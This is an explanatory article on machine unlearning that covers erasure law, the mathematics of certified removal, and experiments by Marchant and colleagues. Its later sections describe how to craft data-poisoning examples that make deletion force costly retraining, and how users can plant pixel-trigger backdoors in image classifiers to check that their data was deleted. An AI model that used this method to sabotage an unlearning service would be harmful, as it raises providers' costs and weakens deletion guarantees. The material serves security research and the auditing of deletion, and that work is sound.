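# Slow-down attacks and backdoor tests on machine unlearning

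## What unlearning promises and how planted data can test it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data. An organisation may need it when it has trained one model on data from many people and one of them asks for deletion. For example, a company might collect handwriting samples from a thousand users and train a classifier (a program that gives each image one of a fixed set of labels) to read digits. If a user withdraws, the company can erase her images from its database in seconds, but this does not change the classifier already trained on them.

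It does so because training has already used the images to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and erasing the images doesn't change those numbers. The company also can't simply subtract the effect of her images from a neural network, for reasons that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*. Training draws small batches of examples at random and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch. Each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so an image that appears early affects every later step, and no efficient formula measures what one example contributed to the final result.

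The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without her images, but each request then takes about as much computation as building the model did, and requests keep arriving for as long as the model is in use. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues in which a quick corrective update ran about a thousand times faster than full retraining. Speedups of that size are the main reason to seek an alternative to retraining.

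### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Exact unlearning retrains the part of the model that was trained on the forget set. That may be the whole model or, under sharded training, one of several sub-models that each learned from a separate portion of the data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to come close to a retrained model. Certified removal is a form of approximate unlearning with a proven bound on how well anyone could distinguish the result from a retrained model.

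A model with a single parameter shows the difference. Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times by averaging four customers' reports of 10, 12, 14 and 40 minutes, which gives 19 minutes. The fourth customer then asks the firm to delete their report, so the forget set is {40} and the retain set is {10, 12, 14}.

- Erasing his row from the firm's records leaves the prediction at 19.
- Exact unlearning averages the retain set again and gives 12.
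- An approximate update might reason that he was one customer in four, and so move the prediction away from him by a quarter of the gap between 40 and 19. That gives 13.75, which is much nearer to 12 but still carries 1.75 minutes of his influence.

The approximation is unnecessary for an average, because a line of arithmetic gives the exact answer. Linear regression and a few other simple models also allow exact updates by formula, as Marchant and colleagues note, but neural networks do not.

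The courier's model is also easy to check, because only one answer is right. Training a neural network, by contrast, involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define successful unlearning in terms of the distribution of models that training could produce. Training on all the data and then unlearning some of it must yield the same distribution as training without the deleted data from the start. They point out that models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that models can also end up with the same parameters after training on different data. Inspecting the parameters of one finished model therefore generally can't establish whether a deletion took place.

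### The right to erasure

Most deletion requests in Europe rest on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It entitles people to have the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process their data, erase that data "without undue delay". *Right of deletion*, a notice from the Spanish tax agency, Agencia Tributaria, lists the first grounds for erasure: the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, or the person objects to the processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

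Article 17 covers personal data, which left regulators to decide whether a trained model contains any. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, addressed the question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal them. Regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of obtaining a training subject's personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. In a commentary on the opinion, Velli (2024) notes that regulators may, on their own initiative, order the deletion of unlawfully processed data.

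In guidance dated 5 January 2026, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French regulator, the CNIL, applies erasure rights to any model that is not anonymous and names retraining as the most effective response. A controller may retrain periodically and handle several requests together, although it must reply to each request within one month, or three in complex cases. The CNIL accepts that a developer may in principle refuse a request because retraining is too expensive, and gives the example of a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model. Where retraining is disproportionate, it recommends filtering the system's outputs, which leaves the model unchanged. It warns that if unlearning techniques improve, controllers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

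Not everyone agrees that cost should count for so much. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 entitles a person to demand full retraining because only retraining has a proved guarantee. Grasshoff and colleagues also find no standard mechanism for verifying that an approximate method has worked. Both the cost of a deletion and the evidence for it therefore matter legally. If a controller can refuse a request because deletion is too expensive, it matters how easily someone can drive up the cost.

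### Two promises, two kinds of planted data

A provider that offers unlearning promises that deletion will take less computation than retraining and that the deleted data will no longer influence the model. Marchant and colleagues observe that much of the early research assumed that users would not try to harm the system. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, observe that it also assumed that providers would delete data when asked. Each group dropped the assumption it had identified and planted data to study unlearning without it.

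The general technique is data poisoning, which means altering training data to change how a model or its maintenance behaves. A slow-down attack tests whether unlearning saves computation by planting examples that take far more computation to delete than ordinary ones. Marchant and colleagues attacked a certified removal method that answers most requests with a fast update but retrains in full when its accumulated error might have grown too large. They measured the retrain interval, the number of deletion requests that fast updates handle before the first full retraining. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the interval was 132 with ordinary examples and about 8 with poisoned ones.

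The classifier's accuracy was 95.4% in both cases, so a provider who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning. The method still removed the deleted data's influence completely, because every full retraining does, but the retraining eliminated most of the computational savings that justified using it.

To test the promise about influence, the tester needs data that leaves a mark they can recognise later, which ordinary examples rarely do. Membership inference tries to work out from a model's answers whether a given example was in its training data. Sommer and colleagues judged it a poor fit for individual users and used backdoors instead, because membership inference is not very accurate on unaltered data and can require auxiliary data and computing power on the same scale as the provider's.

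A backdoor is a learned behavior in which a model gives one chosen answer, the target label, whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the digit classifier example, a user picks four pixel positions before uploading her images and sets those pixels to a fixed value in half of the images. She labels every altered image "7", whatever digit it shows. During training, the classifier learns to read digits and also to associate these four pixels with "7". It still reads a clean 3 as "3", but it reads a 3 with the four altered pixels as "7". *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) writes this as F(x) = y and F(x + Δ) = 7, where F is the model, x is a clean image with true label y, and Δ is the trigger.

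A backdoored model usually, but not always, gives the target label on triggered inputs, so the tester measures the backdoor success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that receive that label. This rate is p if the provider kept the user's data and q if the provider deleted it. Sommer and colleagues ran the four-pixel version on a large set of handwritten characters in ten classes, with one user in twenty planting a personal trigger in half of their images. For users whose data was in the training set, p was about 96%. For users whose data the researchers had left out, q was about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy on clean images was 98.92%, against 98.99% without any backdoors. A user who asks for deletion and still sees "7" on nearly every triggered image has good reason to think that her data is still in the model.

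### Who plants the data, and what they can see

The same planted example can be sabotage or an audit, depending on who plants it. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish three abilities a participant in an unlearning system may have: contributing training data, requesting deletions and querying the model. A slow-down attack requires the first two, while a user running a backdoor test must also be able to query the model, because the evidence is in its answers.

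The hostile user wants to raise the provider's costs. In the attack that Marchant and colleagues describe, this user controls one or more accounts, possibly fake, and can alter the data those accounts submit and then ask for its deletion. The alterations must be small because the provider checks that values are valid and sometimes has staff look through the data. The attacker changes only the inputs and leaves the labels correct. The researchers consider two levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the other users' training data, the type of model and its current parameters, but not the random noise that the provider added during training. The researchers concede that this may be too pessimistic, and they use it to find the worst case. With grey-box access, the attacker knows the type of model but must use substitute data from the same or a similar source.

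**The distrustful user** wants to know whether the provider carried out a deletion. She controls her own data before upload, including the labels, and needs enough of it to establish a backdoor. Afterwards she sees only the model's predictions, not its parameters, other people's data or the provider's storage. Her test can therefore show at most that one particular model no longer reflects her data, and the provider may still have a copy.

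The adversary in this test is the provider, who controls training and may try to remove backdoors from the model while keeping the user's data. Sommer and colleagues therefore require that the provider cannot tell who is sending a query, which users can arrange with anonymous communication tools. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could keep a separate model for each person who asked for deletion, leaving out only that person's data, and use it to answer only that person's queries.

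**The provider checking its own deletion system** can see and change nearly everything. It can plant both kinds of data, time every deletion, and train a reference model on the retain set to compare with the unlearned one. It can also measure p and q on many inputs, whereas a single user has to estimate them from a few. But the provider must control training. A company that only hosts a model somebody else trained cannot plant anything in the original data, and Grasshoff and colleagues point out that such a company may well be the one that receives the erasure request.

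A provider's self-test is good for finding faults but weaker as evidence for outsiders. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, warn that providers may publish only the results that suit them. They cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model could pass one verification criterion and fail another, so a provider with several tests to choose from may be able to publish a favourable result without falsifying anything. An outside reader would want to know which tests the provider ran and whether it chose them before or after seeing the outcomes.

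## Why the cost of certified removal depends on the data

Marchant and colleagues attacked a certified removal method that Guo and colleagues published in 2020 for regularised linear models. The number of fast updates this method can make before it must retrain in full depends on which examples people ask the provider to delete.

### The guarantee

Like Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning, certified removal compares the distribution of models from training and then unlearning with the distribution from training without the deleted example. It requires the two to be close, not identical. Let D be the training data, z the example to delete, A the training algorithm and M the unlearning algorithm. M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every D, every z in D and every set T of possible models,

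P(M(D, z, A(D)) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D \ z) ∈ T) + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here D \ z means the data without z.

Certified removal requires that no kind of model be much more likely to result from unlearning than from retraining without the deleted example, or the reverse. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose a test for traces of the deleted example gives a false alarm on 1% of retrained models. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the test can be positive for at most 2.73% of unlearned models. With ε = 0.1 and the same δ, the limit falls to 1.12%. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which full retraining achieves.

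### Training with a random term

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, θᵀx. For images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the features are 784 pixel values, θ holds 784 weights, and the sign of the score decides between the digits. Training looks for the weights that minimise

R(θ; D) = Σ [ℓ(θᵀx, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²],

where the sum runs over all examples. The loss ℓ penalises scores that disagree with the label y, and the λ term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. The loss must be convex, so that together with the regularisation it gives the objective a single lowest point.

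Guo and colleagues add one more term, bᵀθ, to the training objective. The provider draws each entry of the vector b from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and keeps b secret. The term tilts the objective in a random direction, so training ends at slightly different parameters than it would without the term. This random shift later hides the errors that fast updates leave.

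### The influence-function update

At the lowest point of the objective the gradient is zero, which means that the pulls of all the examples on the weights, together with b, cancel out. Deleting z upsets the balance by exactly the pull that z exerted. The fast update moves the weights to restore it:

Δθ = H⁻¹∇R(θ; z), then θ ← θ + Δθ.

The gradient ∇R(θ; z) is the contribution of z alone to the gradient of the objective. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, and it measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse converts the nonzero gradient left by removing z into a step of about the right length. Statisticians call −Δθ the influence function of z, because it approximates how far adding z to the data would move the weights.

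The courier firm's approximate update was a step of this kind. The firm had predicted 19 minutes and the customer who left had reported 40, a difference of 21. Each customer contributes 1 to H, so H was 4 when all four were counted. Dividing 21 by 4 gave a step of 5.25, which lowered the prediction to 13.75. Counting only the three remaining customers makes H 3 and the step 7, which gives the exact answer of 12.

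Papers define H on different data, which matters to anyone who implements the method. Marchant and colleagues define it on the data before the deletion, whereas Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, define it on the retain set. With thousands of examples, the two versions usually give similar steps, but the error bound described below holds only for the second.

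The courier's step is exact because squared error has constant curvature. The digit classifier uses logistic loss, whose curvature changes as the weights move, so a single step lands near the new minimum and leaves a small gradient, which the method has to track.

### The residual bound

The provider doesn't compute the leftover gradient itself. It keeps an upper limit on the gradient's length, the residual bound β, which starts at zero after training. Each deletion raises it:

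β ← β + γ‖X‖‖Δθ‖‖XΔθ‖.

X is the feature matrix of the retain set, with one row per example. The provider scales the data so that each row has a norm of at most 1.

- γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change as a score changes. It is zero for squared error, so β never grows there, and about 0.096 for logistic loss.
- ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the step. Since no row of X is longer than 1, no example's score changes by more than this, and γ‖Δθ‖ therefore caps the change in curvature at any one example.
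- ‖XΔθ‖ combines the score changes of all retained examples into one length, the square root of the sum of their squares.
- ‖X‖ is the most that the data matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. It carries the errors at individual examples back into an error in the gradient, and for n examples it is at most √n.

The increments add up because each update corrects only for the example it removes, so any error from earlier updates remains. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the errors point in the same direction.

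The step Δθ appears twice in the product, so a deletion that moves the weights three times as far in the same direction adds nine times as much to β. Removing one ordinary image of a 3 from thousands of similar ones hardly moves the weights, but removing an image that strongly influenced the model can move them much further.

### The trigger value

The provider retrains when β exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ))).

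The leftover gradient, g, means that the updated weights don't quite minimize the training loss for the random vector b that the provider drew. They do minimize it exactly for b − g, which retraining on the remaining data could have drawn by chance. Retraining might therefore have produced the same model, and the guarantee depends on how well anyone could tell the random vector from a copy shifted by g. If the shift is short compared with σ, the two normal distributions overlap almost completely. The trigger value is the longest shift for which the proof still guarantees the promised ε and δ.

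Once β exceeds that length, the provider can't prove the guarantee holds. The true error may be much smaller, since β is only an upper limit, but the provider can't base the guarantee on a guess. It discards the fast update, retrains on the remaining data with a fresh b and resets β to zero, so it has to compute both the update and the retraining.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, ln(15,000) is about 9.62, and the square root of twice that is about 4.39. The trigger is therefore about 2.28 for σ = 10 and about 0.228 for σ = 1. It is proportional to σ and ε but changes little with δ. For σ = 10, making δ ten times smaller lowers the trigger only from 2.28 to 2.05.

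Here is a short sequence of requests with a trigger of 2.28. The increments are invented for illustration.

| Request | Added to β | New β | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Fast update |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Fast update |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Fast update |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.96 | Fast update |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.86 | Fast update |
| 6 | 0.45 | 2.31 | Full retraining; β returns to 0 |
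| 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Fast update |

Request 6 triggers retraining, although requests 3 and 5 each used twice as much of the allowance as request 6. A provider who investigated only request 6 would miss the two requests that contributed most. With σ = 1, request 3 would already have triggered retraining.

In Marchant and colleagues' experiment, retraining occurred every 132 ordinary deletions or about every 8 poisoned ones. If the trigger is 2.28, an ordinary deletion adds about 0.017 on average, and a poisoned one adds about 0.28, roughly sixteen times as much.

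### The savings of 2020 and the missing limit on computation

Besides the thousandfold speedup, Marchant and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues' method with handling up to 10,000 updates before it had to retrain, with only a small loss of accuracy. If one retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 updates, the average request takes the equivalent of 1.1 updates when there are 10,000 updates between retrainings, 8.5 when there are 132, and about 112 when there are 8.

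All three averages are compatible with the proof. The definition of certified removal covers every possible training set, so the guarantee about influence holds even for poisoned data. But the definition contains no term for computation, and a provider that retrained after every request would still satisfy it. Marchant and colleagues designed their attack to exploit this omission, and they argue that the theory should treat indistinguishability, computation and accuracy together.

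The definition also leaves out accuracy. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that adding enough noise can make any training algorithm certified. It therefore separately requires the unlearned model to be close to the exact minimum for the retain set.

Adding the same fixed amount to β for every deletion would let the provider know in advance when it will retrain. This amount could be set by replacing each factor in the update of β with its largest possible value, but on the digit task the provider would then have to retrain after every request. With about 12,000 images and λ = 0.001, a single deletion can move the weights by at most about 1/(0.001 × 12,000), or 0.083. Since ‖X‖ is at most √12,000, the worst-case increment is about 0.096 × 12,000 × 0.083², or roughly 8, which is more than three times the trigger of 2.28.

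The average increment for ordinary data, 0.017, is several hundred times smaller than this worst case. Guo and colleagues' method is fast because it measures each deletion's effect on the model. This also makes it vulnerable, since a user who can influence the measurement can influence how much computation removal takes. Marchant and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues for the view that bounds that ignore the data are too loose to be practical.

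In parallel work, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi included computation in their definition of a "strong" unlearning algorithm. According to Marchant and colleagues, an algorithm is strong if its accuracy bounds don't worsen with the number of requests and its computation grows at most logarithmically with that number. In 2022 Marchant and colleagues knew of no experiments with the algorithm that Neel and colleagues proposed.

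### Certified unlearning for deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof requires a convex objective. Deep networks have non-convex objectives, which can have many local minima, and H may have no usable inverse. Later researchers worked around these problems, mostly by fixing the amount of computation before any removal request arrives.

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of Newton step as Guo and colleagues, with two changes. They cap the length of the parameter vector at a constant C during training, and they add a constant to the diagonal of H so that it has a well-behaved inverse. They also estimate the inverse from a chosen number of training examples, so the computation for that part doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The basic procedure adds noise in proportion to a worst-case limit on the distance between the updated model and a retrained one, and has no running bound or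 retraining trigger.

That limit is very loose. It equals 2C(MC + κ)/(κ + e), where M limits how fast H can change, κ is the constant added to H, and e is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Where the objective curves downwards in some direction, e is negative and the limit exceeds 2C. But any two models within the cap are at most 2C apart, so with this bound the provider then needs at least as much noise as if it had skipped the update. The burden from hostile data is now predictable, but the added noise affects every user of the model.

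*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) estimates how each example changed the path of training, without inverting H. Adding the estimates for several separate deletion requests gives the same result as deleting all those examples at once.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Newton step with noisy fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set. The method first shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most C₀. At each step it then computes a gradient on retained data, shortens it to at most C₁, updates the parameters, and adds Gaussian noise. The noise gradually masks the information about the forget set in the old parameters, and the length limits ensure that no example, however unusual, can carry more information than the proof allows.

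The provider chooses the settings that determine the number of noisy steps. In the simplest version, the noise needed per step is smallest when the number of steps is C₀/(ηC₁), where η is the learning rate. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and η = 0.01, this is 200 steps. A version with regularisation needed only 30 steps in an experiment with the same three settings, and every experiment reached its guarantee in fewer than 100. The formula doesn't depend on the deleted examples, and the algorithm never falls back on retraining, so an attacker can't lengthen this phase by choosing which examples to delete.

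But the noisy phase badly damages the model. In the 30-step experiment, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the provider then had to restore it with ordinary fine-tuning, which takes up most of the unlearning time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 20,000 parameters took 10 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 40% accuracy with unlearning and 18 with retraining. Reaching 50% took 23 epochs with unlearning and 30 with retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network was larger and pretrained, and only its last layers had to unlearn. It reached 60% accuracy after 32 epochs with unlearning and 34 with retraining. These savings are far smaller than the thousandfold speedup for linear models.

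The proof also sets no limit on how long the repair takes. Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the data in their main experiments, so it remains open whether a forget set chosen by an attacker would slow the repair.

There may be a deeper reason for the modest savings. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that a method of this type can't guarantee both good accuracy and a shorter running time than retraining. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turns a trained model into an unlearned one with 85% accuracy in 1,000 steps, while retraining needs 10,000. The guarantee covers any two starting models, so 1,000 steps from random parameters must give nearly the same distribution of results as 1,000 steps from the trained model. If the trained start misses 85% in one run out of ten, then with ε = 1 the random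 start can miss it in at most about 27% of runs. But training from random parameters is retraining, so retraining would usually reach 85% in 1,000 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it needs 10,000.

The argument applies only where the number of steps does not depend on the starting model, and it assumes that retraining to a slightly weaker standard takes about as long as to the original one. I think of it as a warning about worst-case guarantees in general, since they protect against starting points that no provider would use.

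Dolgova and Stich replace the worst case with an estimate of how far apart a model trained on all the data and one trained on the retain set usually end up. They make the estimate from ten pairs of training runs, set the noise to match, and add it to one block of parameters at a time. Standard noisy fine-tuning had cut the accuracy of a small image transformer on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 more steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. With the new method, deleting a whole class from CIFAR-10 took 0.85 minutes and left test accuracy at 83.4%, while retraining took 46.37 minutes and reached 86.1%.

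Measuring the distance makes the guarantee depend on the data again. Dolgova and Stich calibrated the distance on random deletions and on deletions of whole classes, and they advise a new calibration if the type of deletion changes substantially. Deleting poisoned examples that move the model unusually far would be such a change. The running time would stay the same, but the certificate would be based on a distance that was too small. If the provider noticed, it could recalculate a weaker guarantee, with a larger ε, for the same model without running the deletion again. Guo and colleagues' method instead handles excess error with more computation.

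In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) show that one to three Newton steps per request are enough for long sequences of deletions from linear models. If the provider may keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the model, one step is enough to certify each release separately, and two are enough to certify the whole sequence of releases together. A provider that keeps only the published, noisy model needs two steps for the separate guarantee and three for the joint one.

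After each step the provider checks the actual gradient on the retain set, which is a more direct test than a running upper limit. If the gradient is still too large after the permitted steps, a fallback procedure keeps optimising on the retained data until the check succeeds. In principle this takes less computation than retraining from scratch, and Shang and colleagues prove that it ends, but they give no fixed number of steps for it. Their limit of one to three steps holds for a class of well-behaved datasets that contains almost every dataset drawn at random from a suitable distribution. An attacker doesn't draw examples at random, so poisoned data may fall outside that class.

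## How poisoned data makes deletion trigger retraining

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced a certified removal method. Under this method, the deletions that move the weights furthest raise the residual bound β fastest, which brings full retraining closer. Anyone who can add unusually influential examples to the training data and then request their deletion can therefore make the provider retrain more often.

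Marchant and colleagues showed how limited alterations can make ordinary examples influential, and measured how much extra retraining this causes. They compare their slow-down attack to a conventional denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service with requests. Most data poisoning aims to spoil a model's predictions, but this attack works just as well if accuracy stays normal. In the most similar attack, Hong and colleagues altered images so that networks designed to stop early on easy inputs took 1.5 to 5 times as long to classify them. That attack slows a model down in use, whereas the slow-down attack causes no delay until the deletion requests arrive.

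### What the attacker may alter

The attacker alters genuine examples but keeps their labels, so a poisoned 3 is still labeled "3". In the white-box experiments, where the attacker knows the rest of the training data, Marchant and colleagues picked some training examples at random and replaced them with versions the attacker had altered. In the grey-box experiments, the attacker altered substitute data, and the researchers added the altered examples to the provider's training data.

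Two limits apply to each altered image. Every pixel must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), because a provider would reject anything else. The sizes of the changes to all 784 pixels must add up to no more than 39.2, a sum called the ℓ₁ norm of the alteration. The attacker can therefore turn 39 pixels from black to white, shift every pixel by 0.05, or do anything in between.

The provider rescales each image to length 1 before training, so multiplying all of an image's pixels by the same factor has no effect. The attacker has to change the pattern of pixel values instead.

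### An optimisation problem with training inside it

Let D_poison be the examples that the attacker controls and D_clean the rest of the training data. The attacker wants to solve

maximise C(θ̂, D_poison) over D_poison,

subject to θ̂ = E[A(D_clean ∪ D_poison)] and to the limits on alteration.

Here C is the cost of deleting the poisoned examples from a model with weights θ̂, A is the training algorithm, and E is the average over the random term that the provider adds during training. The first condition makes the problem hard because the cost depends on the model, and the provider will train the model on the poisoned examples. If the attacker changed a pixel, training would end at different weights, and the cost of deletion would change too. This is a bilevel problem, since one optimisation (training) sits inside another (crafting the poison).

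The courier firm from the earlier example shows the dependence on a small scale. Three customers report delivery times that average 12 minutes, and a fourth reports x. The firm's prediction is then (36 + x)/4, and the gap between the fourth report and the prediction is 0.75(x − 12). A report of 40 gives a gap of 21, not the 28 that separates it from the other customers' average, because the prediction has already moved towards it. An attacker who ignored this would overestimate the gap by a third. But the attacker would still conclude, correctly, that a more extreme report makes a larger gap. If the firm had 12,000 customers, the overestimate would be less than a hundredth of one per cent. (The example illustrates only the dependence, since the courier's β never grows.)

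Marchant and colleagues simplify the problem in stages, first by dropping the average over the provider's random term. The attacker doesn't know this term, but its mean is zero, so they replace the average trained model with the model that training would produce without the term. This is an approximation, since averaging many trained models is not the same as training once on the average objective.

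That leaves the effect of the pixels on the trained weights. An attacker could trace it back through every step of the training program, which would be slow. A shortcut comes from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero at the trained weights, and must still be zero after any small change to the pixels and the retraining that follows. The weights therefore have to move by exactly the amount that cancels the change:

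∂θ̂/∂X_poison = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇R)/∂X_poison,

where X_poison holds the poisoned images, and ∇R and H are the gradient and Hessian of the training objective, as before. With this formula the attacker can account for the dependence exactly, but must still train a new model each time the images change.

The most drastic simplification ignores how the weights depend on the poisoned images. The attacker trains one model on clean data and treats its weights as fixed while altering the images. Marchant and colleagues call this assumption "dubious", since a model that didn't respond to the poisoned examples would have nothing to unlearn. They keep it because the attack works almost as well with it, probably because so few of the training examples are poisoned.

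The search for the altered images then goes as follows.

1. Start with the genuine images and train a model on clean data.
2. Calculate how the cost of deletion would change with each pixel.
3. Move each image in the direction that raises the cost fastest, and halve the step until the cost rises by enough.
4. Replace each result with the nearest image that respects both limits on alteration.
5. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

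This is projected gradient descent, a standard method for crafting misleading inputs to a trained model. It finds a good solution near its starting point, but a better one may exist, so the results below are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

### Three formulas for the cost

Full retraining takes far more computation than a fast update, so the attacker wants β to reach the trigger quickly. Marchant and colleagues tried three formulas for C. In each, Δθ is the step that removes all the poisoned examples at once, and X holds the features of the remaining data.

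- The residual-bound cost, ‖X‖‖Δθ‖‖XΔθ‖, is the amount that the deletion adds to β, apart from a constant factor. Calculating it takes a pass through all the remaining data.
- The influence norm, ‖Δθ‖, is the length of the step alone.
- The gradient norm, ‖∇R(θ̂; D_poison)‖, is the strength with which the poisoned examples pull on the weights. The attacker can calculate it without H. A long step requires a strong pull, but a strong pull doesn't guarantee a long step.

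In the formulas that Guo and colleagues give for logistic regression, an image of length 1 has a gradient norm of one minus the probability that the model assigns to its label, apart from a small regularisation term. If the model is 95% sure that a 3 is a 3, the norm is 0.05. If the attacker alters the image until the model gives "3" a probability of only 30%, the norm is 0.70, which is fourteen times as large. Since β grows with the square of the deletion step, deleting the altered image would add nearly 200 times as much to β as deleting the original, provided that both steps point the same way. An attack that seeks a large gradient norm therefore favours images with correct labels that the model considers unlikely.

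The influence norm also depends on the direction of an image's pull on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the pull most in directions where the other training images barely constrain the weights, for example at pixels that hardly any of them use. Removing a poisoned image that pulls in such a direction therefore moves the weights a long way.

Marchant and colleagues compared the formulas on Binary-MNIST, their subset of the 3s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They poisoned 20 images and ran the search on a single graphics processor. Without poisoning, the retrain interval was 132.

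| Cost formula | Does the attacker account for the poison's effect on the model? | Retrain interval | Crafting time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-bound cost | Yes | 6.96 | 39.2 |
| Residual-bound cost | No | 7.08 | 24.4 |
| Influence norm | Yes | 7.98 | 29.0 |
| Influence norm | No | 8.15 | 8.72 |
| Gradient norm | Yes | 16.34 | 23.1 |
| Gradient norm | No | 19.21 | 3.54 |

Using the influence norm with a fixed model instead of the most careful version lengthens the interval by about one deletion but reduces the attacker's computation by more than three quarters. Marchant and colleagues used this faster version by default in their other experiments. Even the crudest version, which took 3.5 seconds, cut the interval by 85%. An approximate solution does nearly as much damage, so the difficulty of the original problem gives the provider little protection.

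All three formulas assume that the whole poisoned set is removed in one step, whereas the experiments removed the examples one at a time. When the provider deletes a group together, pulls in opposite directions partly cancel, but separate deletions each add a positive amount to β whatever their direction. An attacker who expected separate deletions could instead calculate a formula's value for each example and add up the results, which might work somewhat better.

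### The main results

The provider in these experiments trains a logistic regression classifier. For data with more than two classes, it trains one classifier per class against the rest. The guarantee has ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the regularisation strength λ is 0.001, and the standard deviation σ of the random term is 10. Marchant and colleagues chose these settings to balance accuracy against fast deletion on clean data. They report that with other values of λ and σ on Binary-MNIST, the attack mostly cut the retrain interval by 70–100%.

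Besides the two datasets of digits, they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a set of sensor recordings of people doing six activities, with 561 features per recording. They ran each simulation 100 times and report the means.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Retrain interval, clean → poisoned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
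| MNIST | 40 | 86.7% → 86.7% | 71.6 → 18.5 | 74% |
| Binary-MNIST | 20 | 95.4% → 95.4% | 132 → 8.15 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 75.6% → 75.6% | 119 → 38.9 | 67% |
| Human activity | 20 | 83.8% → 83.6% | 42.2 → 8.95 | 79% |

Only a tiny share of the data was poisoned, so it isn't surprising that accuracy barely changed. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021), an earlier comparison of unlearning methods, counts 11,982 training images in the same subset of 3s and 8s, so 20 poisoned images are 0.17% of them. The 40 poisoned images in full MNIST are less than 0.07% of its 60,000.

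The attack cut the interval to about a sixteenth on Binary-MNIST but only to about a third on Fashion-MNIST. Marchant and colleagues suggest that the attack is weaker on larger datasets because a model trained on more data responds less to any single example. That would fit the difference between Binary-MNIST and full MNIST, but it can't explain why the attack was weaker on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, since the two have the same number of training images. For that difference, they suggest that pictures of clothing vary more in brightness across the whole image, so an alteration of a given total size may have less effect. They didn't test either explanation separately.

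The percentage reduction alone is a poor guide to risk. Poisoning cut the retraining interval by 79% on the activity data and by 94% on Binary-MNIST, yet the poisoned intervals are almost the same, at 8.95 and 8.15 requests. The percentage reduction was smaller on the activity data because ordinary deletions already forced that model to retrain after about 42 requests.

### How much the images have to change

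Marchant and colleagues repeated the Binary-MNIST experiment with looser and tighter limits. They also tried replacing the limit on the total change with a limit on the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm).

| Limit on the total change (ℓ₁) | Retrain interval | Limit on each pixel (ℓ∞) | Retrain interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 0 | 131 |
| 3.92 | 72.3 | 0.05 | 82.2 |
| 39.2 | 8.15 | 0.1 | 48.9 |
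| 392 | 3.42 | 0.5 | 5.63 |
| 784 | 3.54 | 1 | 3.54 |

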